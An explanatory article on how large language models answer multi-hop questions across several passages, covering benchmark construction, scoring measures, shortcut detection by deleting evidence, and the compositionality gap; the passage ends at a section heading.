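# Multi-hop evidence synthesis in large language models: where step-by-step reasoning helps and where it fails

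## What does it mean to combine evidence from several passages?

Multi-hop question answering means answering a question by connecting facts from several passages, because no single passage contains the answer. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan et al., 2026) describes it as using intermediate steps to connect facts that lie in different sources or far apart in one long text. Much ordinary research requires this. *SPD-RAG* (Akay, Kartal et al., 2026) mentions judging a company's financial risks from years of its reports and merging the findings of several scientific papers.

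People increasingly give such questions to large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to continue a given text. The model receives the question and the passages together as one input, called the context. The user may paste in the passages, or a search program may look for relevant text and add it, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Either way, the context usually contains a lot of text that is irrelevant to the question.

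### One example in four passages

The example below is invented, people and places included. A model receives four passages:

- Passage A: Marta Voss designed the Orlin Bridge.
- Passage B: Marta Voss was born in Telmark.
- Passage C: Piet Kran designed the Orlin Tunnel.
- Passage D: Piet Kran was born in Sundby.

The question "Where was the designer of the Orlin Bridge born?" takes two hops to answer. A hop is one step from a known item to a new fact, usually supported by one passage. The first hop goes from the Orlin Bridge to its designer, Marta Voss (passage A), and the second goes from Voss to Telmark, where Voss was born (passage B). Voss is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links one hop to the next and that the question does not name. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) explains the term with the question of when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born,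 where the bridge entity is Thom Yorke.

Passages A and B are gold passages, meaning that the question's author marked them as necessary for the answer. C and D are distractors, which are passages in the context that the answer does not need. Both are misleadingly similar to the evidence, but a passage on an unrelated topic, such as beekeeping, would also be a distractor.

Researchers count hops differently. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, call the notion "somewhat abstract" and note that datasets differ a lot as a result. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) counts the separate contexts the reader needs, however many inferences the reader draws. Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, write each hop as a triple of subject, relation and object, which for passage A would be (Orlin Bridge, designer, Marta Voss). Both methods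 count two hops for the Orlin question. They would give different counts if one passage read "Marta Voss, who was born in Telmark, designed the Orlin Bridge", because that sentence holds two triples in a single context.

To answer the question, a model has to complete three steps, and it can fail at any of them. First, it has to find passages A and B among the four. Next, it has to link them by treating Marta Voss in both passages as the same person and carrying her name from one to the other. Finally, it has to infer the answer from the linked facts. Yun and colleagues divide the work in nearly the same way, into identifying, linking and aggregating evidence.

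Passage B is hard to find because it does not mention the Orlin Bridge. A search for the words in the question returns A, and probably C, since both contain "Orlin". The reader can tell B from D only after learning the name Marta Voss, so finding and linking have to alternate. This question requires almost no inference, because B states the birthplace. Working out which of the two designers was born further north would require much more, because the reader would have to know where the towns named in the passages are.

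A wrong answer does not show which operation failed. A model that replies "Sundby" may have missed passage A and chosen the other designer, or it may have found both A and B but matched the designer with the wrong birthplace.

### Direct answers, prompted steps and reasoning models

A model can reply to the Orlin question in two ways.

| Direct answer | Step-by-step answer |
|---|---|
| Telmark. | Passage A gives Marta Voss as the designer of the Orlin Bridge. Passage B gives Telmark as the birthplace of Marta Voss. So the designer of the Orlin Bridge was born in Telmark. |

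Direct answering means giving the answer with no written intermediate steps. In a longer reply, the text before the conclusion is called a reasoning trace. A model that writes no trace may still have connected the facts internally, which researchers call latent reasoning.

The older way to obtain a trace is to prompt the model for one. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this by adding working to the solved examples in the prompt. Standard prompts at the time put a few such examples before the new question but gave only the answers. In one example with working, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, so he has 5 + 6 = 11. The model then wrote out working for the new problem as well. A bare instruction such as "Let's think step by step" can have the same effect. Both are forms of chain-of-thought prompting,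 which changes the model's input without changing the model.

A reasoning model writes a long trace before it answers because training has made it do so by default. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes the development from chain-of-thought prompting through STaR, a 2022 method in which a model generates traces and is then trained on those that end in the correct answer. Today's reasoning models extend that idea with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely.

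*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one such recipe in detail. DeepSeek-AI trained a first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program can check. The model had to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. It made 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt received one reward for a correct final answer and another, of equal weight, for keeping to the format. The training procedure then scored each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 attempts keep to the format and four are correct. Counting 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes attempts with positive scores more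 likely and those with negative scores less likely. The reward does not depend on whether the reasoning is sound. The released model, DeepSeek-R1, went through further stages, partly because the first version's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka calls such models a standard part of model releases, less than two years after OpenAI's o1 made the idea popular. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, describes "internal reasoning tokens" (words or pieces of words) that the models generate before the response.

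Direct answering has become harder to arrange. OpenAI lists a reasoning setting of "none" for GPT-6.1 Terra but not for GPT-6.1 Sol. According to Anthropic, thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.1, and a request to disable it returns an error. Even when thinking can be turned off, doing so does not guarantee a direct answer, because a model in non-thinking mode can still write a step-by-step solution in its ordinary reply, as *HyperThink* (2026) points out. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore classify replies by their text, regardless of the setting. They separate the final answer from all visible text before it, and under their strictest measure a reply is answer-only when it has no substantive text besides the answer. The reply "Marta Voss designed it, so Telmark" would fail this measure despite being short, while "Telmark" alone would pass.

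### Forms of question

The Orlin question is a bridge question because answering it requires identifying an entity that the question doesn't name. In a comparison question, both things are named, and the answer depends on the same property of each. For example, "Were Marta Voss and Piet Kran born in the same town?" can be answered from passages B and D, read in either order, with no bridge entity. If the question is instead whether the designers of the bridge and the tunnel were born in the same town, all four passages are gold. C and D were distractors for the Orlin question, so whether a passage is gold or a distractor depends on the question.

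When Yang and colleagues sorted 100 of their own questions by hand, 42 needed a bridge entity to complete a second hop and 27 were comparisons. Another 15 were neither type and required finding the one entity that meets several conditions, such as the former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates nicknamed "The Cobra".

Chains can also be longer. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) includes the three-hop question "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and the currency there is the pound sterling. With four hops, the path may branch. One question in the paper is about the number of Germans in a former colony. The reader must combine two clues, the continent of Aruba (South America) and the country of Prazeres (Portugal), to identify the colony as Brazil and then find the figure of 5 million. The paper represents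 such questions as graphs, with an arrow wherever one step needs the result of another. Longer chains are harder to complete because each hop can introduce an error. If a model gets each hop right 90% of the time, and the hops are independent, it completes two hops 81% of the time and four hops only about 66%.

Aggregation questions require evidence from many passages but not a long chain of reasoning. For example, when a model counts all the structures in a region whose designers were born in Telmark, overlooking one passage makes the total wrong. Akay and colleagues use Loong, a benchmark that supplies about eleven financial reports or academic papers per question. Every document is relevant, though most of the text in each may not be.

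### Five datasets and their construction

Yang and colleagues used Wikipedia's hyperlinks to build HotpotQA because, in pilot studies, crowd workers could seldom think of a meaningful question to connect an arbitrary set of paragraphs. They paired the opening paragraph of one article with that of another article it links to, as an article on the Orlin Bridge might link to one on Marta Voss, and had workers write a question that needed both. For comparison questions, they took pairs from 42 hand-picked lists of similar things. The workers also marked the sentences that determine the answer, called "supporting facts". In the distractor setting, the eight extra paragraphs come from a word-matching search with the question as the query, so they tend to resemble passage C more than a page on beekeeping. In the full-wiki setting, the system has to search for the gold paragraphs itself.

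In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) generated questions from templates instead of having people write them. Their dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, fills the templates with facts from Wikidata, a database that stores statements as triples. One triple links the film *La La Land* to its distributor and another links the distributor to its founder, so the two can be combined into a question about the founder. A program checked that the first article mentioned the bridge entity (here, the distributor) but not the answer. Some questions rest on one of 28 logical rules. For example, Abraham Lincoln's mother was Nancy Hanks Lincoln and her father was James Hanks, so a question about Lincoln's maternal grandfather takes two hops. *ConRAG* (2026) observes that the wording of such a question gives no hint of the bridge entity.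 The templates made a very large dataset possible, but Trivedi and colleagues object that such a limited set of handwritten rules also makes the questions easy for large models.

Their own dataset, MuSiQue, starts from single-hop questions in five older collections. They joined two questions when the answer to one was a named entity that appeared in the other. To block shortcuts, which reach the right answer while skipping one or more of the intended hops, they blanked out that entity in the second question and gave trained models the question and its passages. If the models still did well, they discarded the pair. The Orlin question would have a good chance of passing this test, because the text has two candidate answers to "Where was ___ born?" Without passage D it would probably fail, because the text would mention only one birthplace and a model could answer without knowing who designed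 the bridge. Crowd workers then phrased the surviving chains as natural questions. A second version, MuSiQue-Full, pairs each question with a twin whose passages lack the answer to one of the steps, so the correct response is that the question can't be answered from the text.

In *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*, Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2024) first had a language model write the questions for their dataset, FRAMES. More than 30% contained invented material, so they turned to human annotators. About seven in ten of the final questions need two or three Wikipedia articles, and the rest need more. Many also require more than lookup. For one, the reader must work out the year Leonardo DiCaprio won his best actor Oscar, go back sixteen years, and find who won for costume design. Krishna and colleagues ran models with the question alone, with two or four articles from a keyword search, and with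 all the articles needed to answer it. These are very different tests, so a FRAMES score means little unless the reader knows which one produced it. Tao and colleagues note that FRAMES links each question to its sources but does not annotate the hops.

*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) differs most from the Orlin example. The researchers asked 97 annotators to upload long documents they had read or used themselves, and to write a multiple-choice question about them with supporting evidence. Annotators were not allowed to write simple lookup questions. A question went back for revision if three language models all answered it correctly, or if a human reviewer with a search function did so within three minutes. Only a quarter of the questions draw on several documents, which include research papers, legal texts, financial reports and news, and half of those questions come with more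 than about 34,000 words of text.

| Dataset | Built by | Questions | What the model reads | What the makers marked as needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Yang and colleagues | 112,779 | 10 paragraphs, or a search over the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles | 2 paragraphs and the key sentences in them |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Ho and colleagues | 192,606 | 10 paragraphs | 2 or 4 paragraphs, key sentences and the triples |
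| MuSiQue | Trivedi and colleagues | 24,814, each with an unanswerable twin in MuSiQue-Full | 20 paragraphs | 2 to 4 paragraphs, with every sub-question and its answer |
| FRAMES | Krishna and colleagues | 824 | No articles, retrieved articles or all gold articles | 2 to 15 whole articles |
| LongBench v2 | Bai and colleagues | 503, of which 125 use several documents | 8,000 to 2 million words | Evidence supplied by the annotator |

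### Scoring an answer

HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue have short answers, and researchers usually score models on them with two measures from *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier dataset of questions on single passages. Exact match gives full credit if the model's answer is identical to a reference answer, and no credit otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts. The final score is the average over all questions.

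Suppose that the reference answer is "Telmark" and the model writes "the town of Telmark". Exact match is 0. For F1, drop "the", which leaves three words, one of them correct. Precision, the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, is 1/3. Recall, the share of the reference's words that the model produced, is 1. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum:

2 × (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5

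Scoring by word overlap can give a correct answer only half marks. Worse, if the reference is "12 May 1931" and the model writes "12 May 1913", the wrong date earns 0.67 because two of the three words match. Averaging over thousands of questions reduces some of this error, but a model that tends to reply in full phrases will still look weaker than it is.

Bai and colleagues consider F1 unreliable, so LongBench v2 gives each question four fixed options, though this means blind guessing scores 25%. Krishna and colleagues use a language model to judge whether an answer to a FRAMES question matches the reference, and report that it agreed with human graders 96% of the time.

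All of these measures depend only on the answer. Yang and colleagues also score the supporting facts that a system picks out. They multiply the answer's precision by the evidence's precision, do the same for recall, and compute a joint F1 from the two products. If a system answers "Telmark" but cites only passage A, the answer is perfect, but the evidence has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so the joint F1 is 0.67.

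## Does a correct answer show that the model combined the passages?

A correct answer alone does not show that the model combined the passages. A model can answer "Telmark" without connecting passage A, which names Marta Voss as the designer of the Orlin Bridge, to passage B, which gives Voss's birthplace. Tao and colleagues describe three ways a model can reach the answer without following the intended chain. It can recall the answer from training, follow a shorter path that nobody marked, or rely on a surface cue.

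### Three shortcuts to "Telmark"

If the Orlin Bridge were real and famous, a model might have learned during training where its designer came from, and could answer without reading the passages. When Yun and colleagues asked a model who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*, it correctly named Mike Medavoy with no passages in its context.

The model can answer without combining passages if another passage contains the whole answer. For example, a history of Telmark might mention that the designer of the Orlin Bridge was born there. The question's author marked only A and B as gold, but this passage makes both unnecessary.

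A model can use a surface cue to pick the answer by its type, as it could with Telmark if passage D did not supply a second birthplace. In another example from Yun and colleagues, the model was asked which county Mark Dismore's birthplace is in. It correctly answered "Hancock County", a name that appears in a passage about the city of Greenfield. When asked where Dismore was born, it replied that the question was unanswerable.

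As models learn more, they can answer more questions from memory. BrowseComp is a set of questions meant to require long web searches. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that MiniMax M2.5, with no search tool, answered 44.5% of them correctly at least once in four attempts. For the same paper, people wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model tested scored below 2% on the new questions. With search, models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed about the same effort for both sets. A good part of the BrowseComp scores therefore seems to come from what the models already knew.

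### Early tests, 2019 to 2024

Researchers found shortcuts in HotpotQA within a year of its release. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to read each of the ten paragraphs separately and answer from the one it rated most likely to contain the answer. This system could not connect two paragraphs, yet it scored 67 F1 when the best system on the leaderboard scored about 70.

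Graduate students could do the same, scoring 87 F1 on bridge questions with all ten paragraphs and 82 when the researchers withheld one of the two gold paragraphs. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand and found that only 27 needed both hops. In 35, one hop was enough because the distractors were too weak. One such question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects, and only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal. In another 26, part of the question was enough to identify the answer regardless of the distractors.

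In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) tried to block these routes by adding documents. They copied the passage that contains the answer and changed its title and the answer. For the Orlin question, the copy of passage B might read "Lena Fries was born in Dunholm". The correct answer is still Telmark, but a model that looks for any birthplace now has one more to choose from. A standard model's exact match score fell from 42.3% to 26.7%. In 96% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the new answer included text from an added document.

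These experiments showed that models can take shortcuts, but did not measure how much of a given model's score comes from them. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to estimate this. It defines disconnected reasoning as reaching the answer by combining outputs from separate parts of the evidence, without using either part to interpret the other. On the Orlin question, the test would run the model once without passage A and once without passage B, then keep the more confident answer. If that answer is "Telmark", the model did not need to connect the passages, since it never saw both together. With more than two gold passages, the researchers try every way of dividing them into two groups (seven ways for four passages) and count the question as open to disconnected reasoning if any division produces the correct answer.

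By this test, only about 18 of the 72 F1 points that XLNet, a strong model of the time, scored on HotpotQA came from connecting facts. A much simpler, older model got about the same number that way, so most of XLNet's apparent improvement over it was in disconnected reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues mention two weaknesses of the test. A model may behave differently when it sees only part of the text, and a model that already knows one of the facts will fail the test even if it connects that fact to the other. The second weakness is a bigger problem now than in 2020, because models know much more.

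Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, repeated some of this work on large language models. Llama-2-13B scored 69 F1 on ordinary HotpotQA questions and still scored 44 after they removed the paragraph with the bridge entity. Jiang and Bansal's documents no longer affected its score, so Bhuiya and colleagues wrote more convincing distractors, in which a complete false chain differs from the true one in a single detail. One question asks for the capacity of the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs played their home games. A false paragraph says that the team played its *playoff* games at Maple Leaf Arena, and another says that this arena holds 4,500. With four false paragraphs of this kind, GPT-3.5 fell from 78.5 to 43.1 F1 and GPT-4 lost 14 points, while people had no difficulty. Current models also answer most of these questions correctly.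 Tao and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on a sample of 300, with two false paragraphs per question, and the models averaged 87.8% correct.

### Deleting the evidence

A fall in accuracy shows that distractors make a test harder. It does not show that the remaining correct answers depend on every hop. Tao and colleagues test this directly by deleting the evidence for one hop at a time and asking the question again. They call their measure the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR). Among questions that a model answers correctly with the full text, it is how often removing one needed piece of evidence makes the answer wrong:

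BNR = (1/N) × Σ (wᵢ / hᵢ)

Here N is the number of questions the model answered correctly with the full text, hᵢ is the number of hops whose evidence the researchers delete in turn for question i, and wᵢ is how many of those deletions lead to a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers three questions correctly:

| Question | Deletions tested | Deletions that make the answer wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
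| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

The BNR is (1.00 + 0.50 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.58. Pooling all eight deletions would give 4/8 = 0.50, because the four-hop question would count twice as much as each of the others. The calculation excludes any question that the model got wrong with the full text.

Deleting text might also disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to the evidence, so as a control the researchers deleted a similar amount of text that the question did not need. Besides the three standard datasets and the false chains of Bhuiya and colleagues, they used FalseCoTQA, a 2025 dataset that adds false chains to MuSiQue questions. The figures are averages for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max.

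| Dataset | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, other text deleted | Accuracy, one hop's evidence deleted | BNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% | 27.4% |
| HotpotQA | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% | 16.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% | 17.0% |
| FalseCoTQA | 63.8% | 59.9% | 36.3% | 43.5% |
| Plausible distractors | 87.8% | 86.4% | 44.8% | 48.9% |

The controls hardly change accuracy on the three standard datasets, so the losses in the fourth column come from missing evidence. But those losses are small. On MuSiQue, whose makers filtered out questions with shortcuts, correct answers stay correct after nearly three quarters of the deletions. On the other two standard datasets, they stay correct after more than four fifths.

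We can't tell from these figures which shortcut a model used. Some of the answers that stayed correct may also be lucky guesses, since a model missing half the evidence for a yes-or-no comparison can still be right half the time. Either way, a high score on these datasets is weak evidence that a model can combine passages.

### REALHOP: making every hop count

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions so that each answer would depend on every hop. Their method, REALHOP, uses language models to plan and write the changes.

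It first gives invented names to the entities in the question, the evidence and the answer, while keeping the relations between them. It then inserts the renamed facts into the passages that held the original evidence. The original text stays as background, but it is about different people and places from those in the question. It also splits some facts across two sentences. For example, one sentence lists a manuscript as entry E7 in an exhibition catalogue, and another names the museum that displays entry E7.

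REALHOP then adds competing paths, which are complete chains that lead to a different answer because one relation is slightly wrong. For the Orlin question, the text might say that Ines Dahl *restored* the Orlin Bridge and that Dahl was born in Hestad. The text then gives birthplaces for two people linked to the bridge, and the model has to distinguish the restorer from the designer. Another path might say that Voss *died* in Kelvik. Competing paths are harder to rule out than passages C and D, which concern the designer of a tunnel. Each hop has at least one competing path with its error at that hop.

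Programs and language models check the questions for ambiguity and unintended correct answers. Tao and colleagues did not use the deletion tests to decide which questions to keep, so selection does not explain a high BNR. Human annotators accepted 98 of 100 sampled questions.

The average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. Accuracy with the full text fell, but only to between 68.5% and 83.5%, depending on the model. Models answered fewer questions correctly in the harder version, which could distort the comparison, so the researchers repeated it using only questions that a model answered correctly in both versions. BNR rose by almost the same amount, 67 to 70 points.

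Guessing cannot explain these results. A model that picked at random among the candidate answers would have a high BNR on a hard test, because it would rarely repeat a lucky answer after a deletion. But at 75% accuracy, its BNR would be only about 25%. It would also lose correct answers just as often when the researchers deleted irrelevant text as a control as when they deleted evidence. Instead, about 90% or more of correct answers stayed correct after the control deletions, while only about 6% stayed correct after evidence was deleted.

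The competing paths may also pull a model away from an answer it would otherwise have given. In an experiment in *LiveBrowseComp*, six models searched a collection that held only irrelevant or misleading documents. On average they answered 6.2% of the questions, compared with 26.1% when they had no search tool. Many of the models evidently gave up answers they could have recalled. A wrong answer after a passage is deleted therefore doesn't prove that the passage was the model's only source, because the remaining text may have misled the model. This may inflate the BNR for Bhuiya and colleagues' plausible distractors, which keep real names. It matters less for REALHOP, where the answer is an invented name that no model could recall.

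### Which changes make the difference?

Tao and colleagues tested several versions of 73 questions to separate the effect of renaming from the effect of competition. In a "strict" competing path, only the targeted hop is wrong, while a "flexible" path may go wrong at a later hop instead. The six earlier models include GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and the three current models are the ones in the audit above.

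| Version | Accuracy, earlier models | Accuracy, current models | BNR, current models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 65.5% | 94.9% | 23.3% |
| Renamed, no competing paths | 58.8% | 93.0% | 57.9% |
| Renamed, flexible paths | 34.2% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| Renamed, strict paths | 25.3% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Renamed, both kinds of path | 19.5% | 82.8% | 91.3% |

Rewriting the evidence under new names more than doubled the BNR of current models and lowered their accuracy by only two points. With new names, models can't benefit from recall or get the answer from the rest of the text by another route. The remaining gain came from adding competing paths, which stop a model from picking an answer just because it is the only one of the right type. Both kinds of shortcut therefore seem to matter about equally, although the sample is small and the researchers did not test competing paths without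 renaming.

For the earlier models, by contrast, most of the losses came from the competing paths. Even DeepSeek R1, the strongest of them, fell from 84.9% to 37.0%. These models gave too few correct answers for a useful BNR. Current models are far better at rejecting a path with one wrong relation, but on the full set of 790 questions, between 64% and 70% of their wrong answers were still the endpoint of a competing path.

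The method also worked on FRAMES, where BNR rose from 7–8% to 89–90%, though the test used only 81 questions. FRAMES does not mark its hops, so a language model had to infer them. The starting figure may be so low partly because long articles can repeat a fact, and the deletions can miss some of the repetitions.

### Sixteen models on long texts

Tao and colleagues also built 216 questions with evidence scattered through the long documents of LongBench v2. The prompts range from about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens. The models answered the new questions both in their own words and as multiple choice. The table compares their accuracy in each format with their accuracy on the original multiple-choice questions. Accuracy for answers in the models' own words is averaged over three runs.

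| Model | LongBench v2 | REALHOP, own words | REALHOP, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.4% | 82.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.1% | 64.5% | 75.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7% | 54.5% | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.8% | 52.6% | 79.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 65.3% | 42.4% | 60.2% |
| Hy4 Preview | 64.4% | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 68.1% | 41.2% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 37.5% | 56.9% |
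| Qwen 3.8 Max | 63.9% | 36.4% | 60.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 64.8% | 30.9% | 53.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 63.0% | 30.2% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.2% | 29.5% | 38.9% |
| GLM 5.2 | 61.6% | 27.2% | 50.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | 66.7% | 27.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 62.5% | 26.4% | 35.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 58.3% | 26.1% | 49.5% |

On the original questions, only 14 points separate the best model from the worst. On the new ones, scores range from 26.1% to 82.6%, and the ranking changes a lot, with Gemini 3.5 Flash dropping from first place to twelfth. The answer format does not explain the wider range, because multiple choice gives a spread of 59 points. In three models the researchers tested with deletions, BNR was between 96.5% and 98.1%.

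The two sets of questions are less similar than the table suggests. Each new question is built on an invented chain of facts and copies only the style of the original task. The new questions test whether a model can find a few planted facts and choose between similar relations, while the LongBench v2 questions test many other kinds of understanding. A model could do well on one set and only moderately well on the other.

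Every model in this table ran at its highest available reasoning effort, and the prompt asked for only the answer. Without runs at lower effort to compare, the results do not show how much reasoning contributed. BNR measures whether a correct answer depends on the evidence in the text, not how the model processed that evidence internally.

### CRiT-QA: changed facts and false chains

Yun and colleagues also started from MuSiQue and combined new facts with false chains, but they left the questions unchanged. In their dataset, CRiT-QA, a language model replaces the intermediate and final answers with invented ones and rewrites the gold passages to match. For the Orlin question, the passages might now say that Ola Brandt designed the bridge and was born in Verhaven. If the bridge were real, the text would contradict what a model had learned about it. REALHOP avoids this conflict by renaming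 the entities in the question too.

Each question also comes with as many false chains as it has hops, and each chain departs from the correct one at a different hop. Yun and colleagues measured the effect of each change on two models, using exact match:

| Text supplied | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original gold passages only | 34.96% | 59.08% |
| Rewritten gold passages only | 24.77% | 50.86% |
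| Rewritten gold passages and false chains | 19.30% | 47.74% |
| No passages | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row confirm that the models could not recall the new answers. Changing the facts lowered both models' scores more than adding false chains did. The current models tested on REALHOP showed the opposite pattern, losing two points from renaming and ten from competing paths. This may be because the changed facts in CRiT-QA conflict with what the models memorized, but the models and the scoring also differ.

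The effect of the false chains on Gemini-2.5-Pro is uncertain. It is about three points, but the paper reports two scores for the model on the complete dataset, 47.74% here and 44.27% in the main results. The paper doesn't explain this gap, which is as large as the effect.

Exact match also falls as questions get longer:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.89% | 45.13% | 40.74% |
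| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.52% | 39.74% | 31.11% |
| GPT-4o | 43.84% | 36.71% | 31.85% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 20.88% | 15.53% | 7.41% |

This decline cannot be attributed to the number of hops alone, because longer questions also have more distractors. A four-hop question comes with four false chains, compared with two for a two-hop question. Yun and colleagues intended difficulty to grow in this way, but their results cannot separate the two causes.

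### Does a harder test measure the right thing?

Harder distractors do not necessarily make a test more valid. When Min and colleagues chose new distractors to fool their one-paragraph model, its score fell from 67 to 47 F1. After they retrained it on distractors of the same kind, its score rose to 60. The model still could not connect two paragraphs, so most of the fall had come from the distractors being unfamiliar, not from the questions now requiring a second hop. For some questions, no distractor can make a second passage necessary. Jiang and Bansal give the example of who produced Jennifer Kent's first film, where a single document names the film, the director and the producers.

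The audit by Tao and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Current models answered only 63.8% of FalseCoTQA questions correctly, against 87.8% with the plausible distractors, yet FalseCoTQA's BNR was slightly lower. The comparison is rough because the questions differ. The renamed REALHOP questions without competing paths are better evidence because they correspond one to one. Their BNR rose by 35 points while accuracy barely changed, so a test can become much more valid without becoming much harder. Nobody has reported a deletion test for CRiT-QA, so it is unknown how far correct answers depend on each hop. Its lower scores show that it is harder than MuSiQue, and the models' failure without any passages shows that they cannot answer it from memory.

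Editing the text can also create a new shortcut. In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied a related task, in which a model judges whether a set of passages is sufficient to answer a question. Researchers often make an insufficient set by changing the bridge entity in one passage, so that passage A names Marta Voss but passage B gives someone else's birthplace. Han and colleagues used a language model to rate how probable the wording of each passage was, without comparing it with the other passages. This method detected the edits well enough to score 0.997 at telling intact sets from broken ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Deleting a passage also leaves traces, and on MuSiQue a simple classifier based on features such as word overlap and length scored 0.922 at recognising sets with a missing hop.

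This is less of a problem for tests that ask for an answer, because noticing an edit does not reveal where Marta Voss was born, but it could still help a model choose between passages. In CRiT-QA, the correct passages are rewritten encyclopedia paragraphs and the false ones are short texts written from scratch, so a model might learn to prefer one style. Yun and colleagues acknowledge the risk of such artifacts but did not test for them. In REALHOP, language models write both the correct and the competing facts as added sentences. Spotting these sentences would make the evidence easier to find, but the model would still have to choose between the paths.

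REALHOP's strongest results come from invented names and may not carry over to ordinary questions. Three models depended on the evidence for 94.4% of hops when the names were invented, but only 27.4% when the names were real. If someone asks one of these models about a famous bridge and supplies documents, the model may well answer correctly while relying little on them.

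## Why might writing out intermediate steps help?

To answer "Telmark" immediately, a model has to connect the Orlin Bridge to Marta Voss, and Voss to Telmark, without writing Voss's name. Models have often failed at this even when they could recall each fact separately. The case for writing out the steps depends on why models fail, and on whether they also fail when the facts are in the text they are given.

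### Knowing both facts but missing the answer

Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap in 2022, in a paper that also proposed self-ask, a prompt that has a model pose and answer its own sub-questions. The gap counts only questions whose separate hops a model answers correctly, and gives the share of them for which it gets the combined question wrong:

gap = 1 − (both hops and the combined question correct) / (both hops correct)

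Suppose a model answers 100 two-hop questions from memory. It gets both hops right for 80 of them, but answers the combined question correctly for only 48 of those 80. The gap is the share of the 80 that it gets wrong, or 1 − 48/80 = 40%. This calculation leaves out the other 20 questions because the model lacked at least one of the facts it needed.

Press and colleagues found the gap in GPT-3 models, using questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured it in later models. The table shows averages over four tasks, one of which requires identifying a book's author and then the author's birth year. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

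| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | 18% |

Increasing model size helped less and less, and the gap was no smaller for the Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters than for the one with 70 billion. The reasoning models did better than ordinary models of the same generation, but OpenAI has not published enough about o4-mini to show why.

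Small models still show a large gap between answering each hop and answering the combined question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026) tested three models with under two billion parameters on 20 chains. It reports that each model got at least 19 of the first hops and all 20 second hops right, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions in their first wording. The models typically stopped at the bridge entity, for example answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

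The gap is also larger for three or four hops than for two. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorted the answers of Llama 3 8B by whether the model knew the separate facts. The paper's counts imply a gap of 41% for two hops and 59% for both three and four.

### Where the bridge entity appears inside the network

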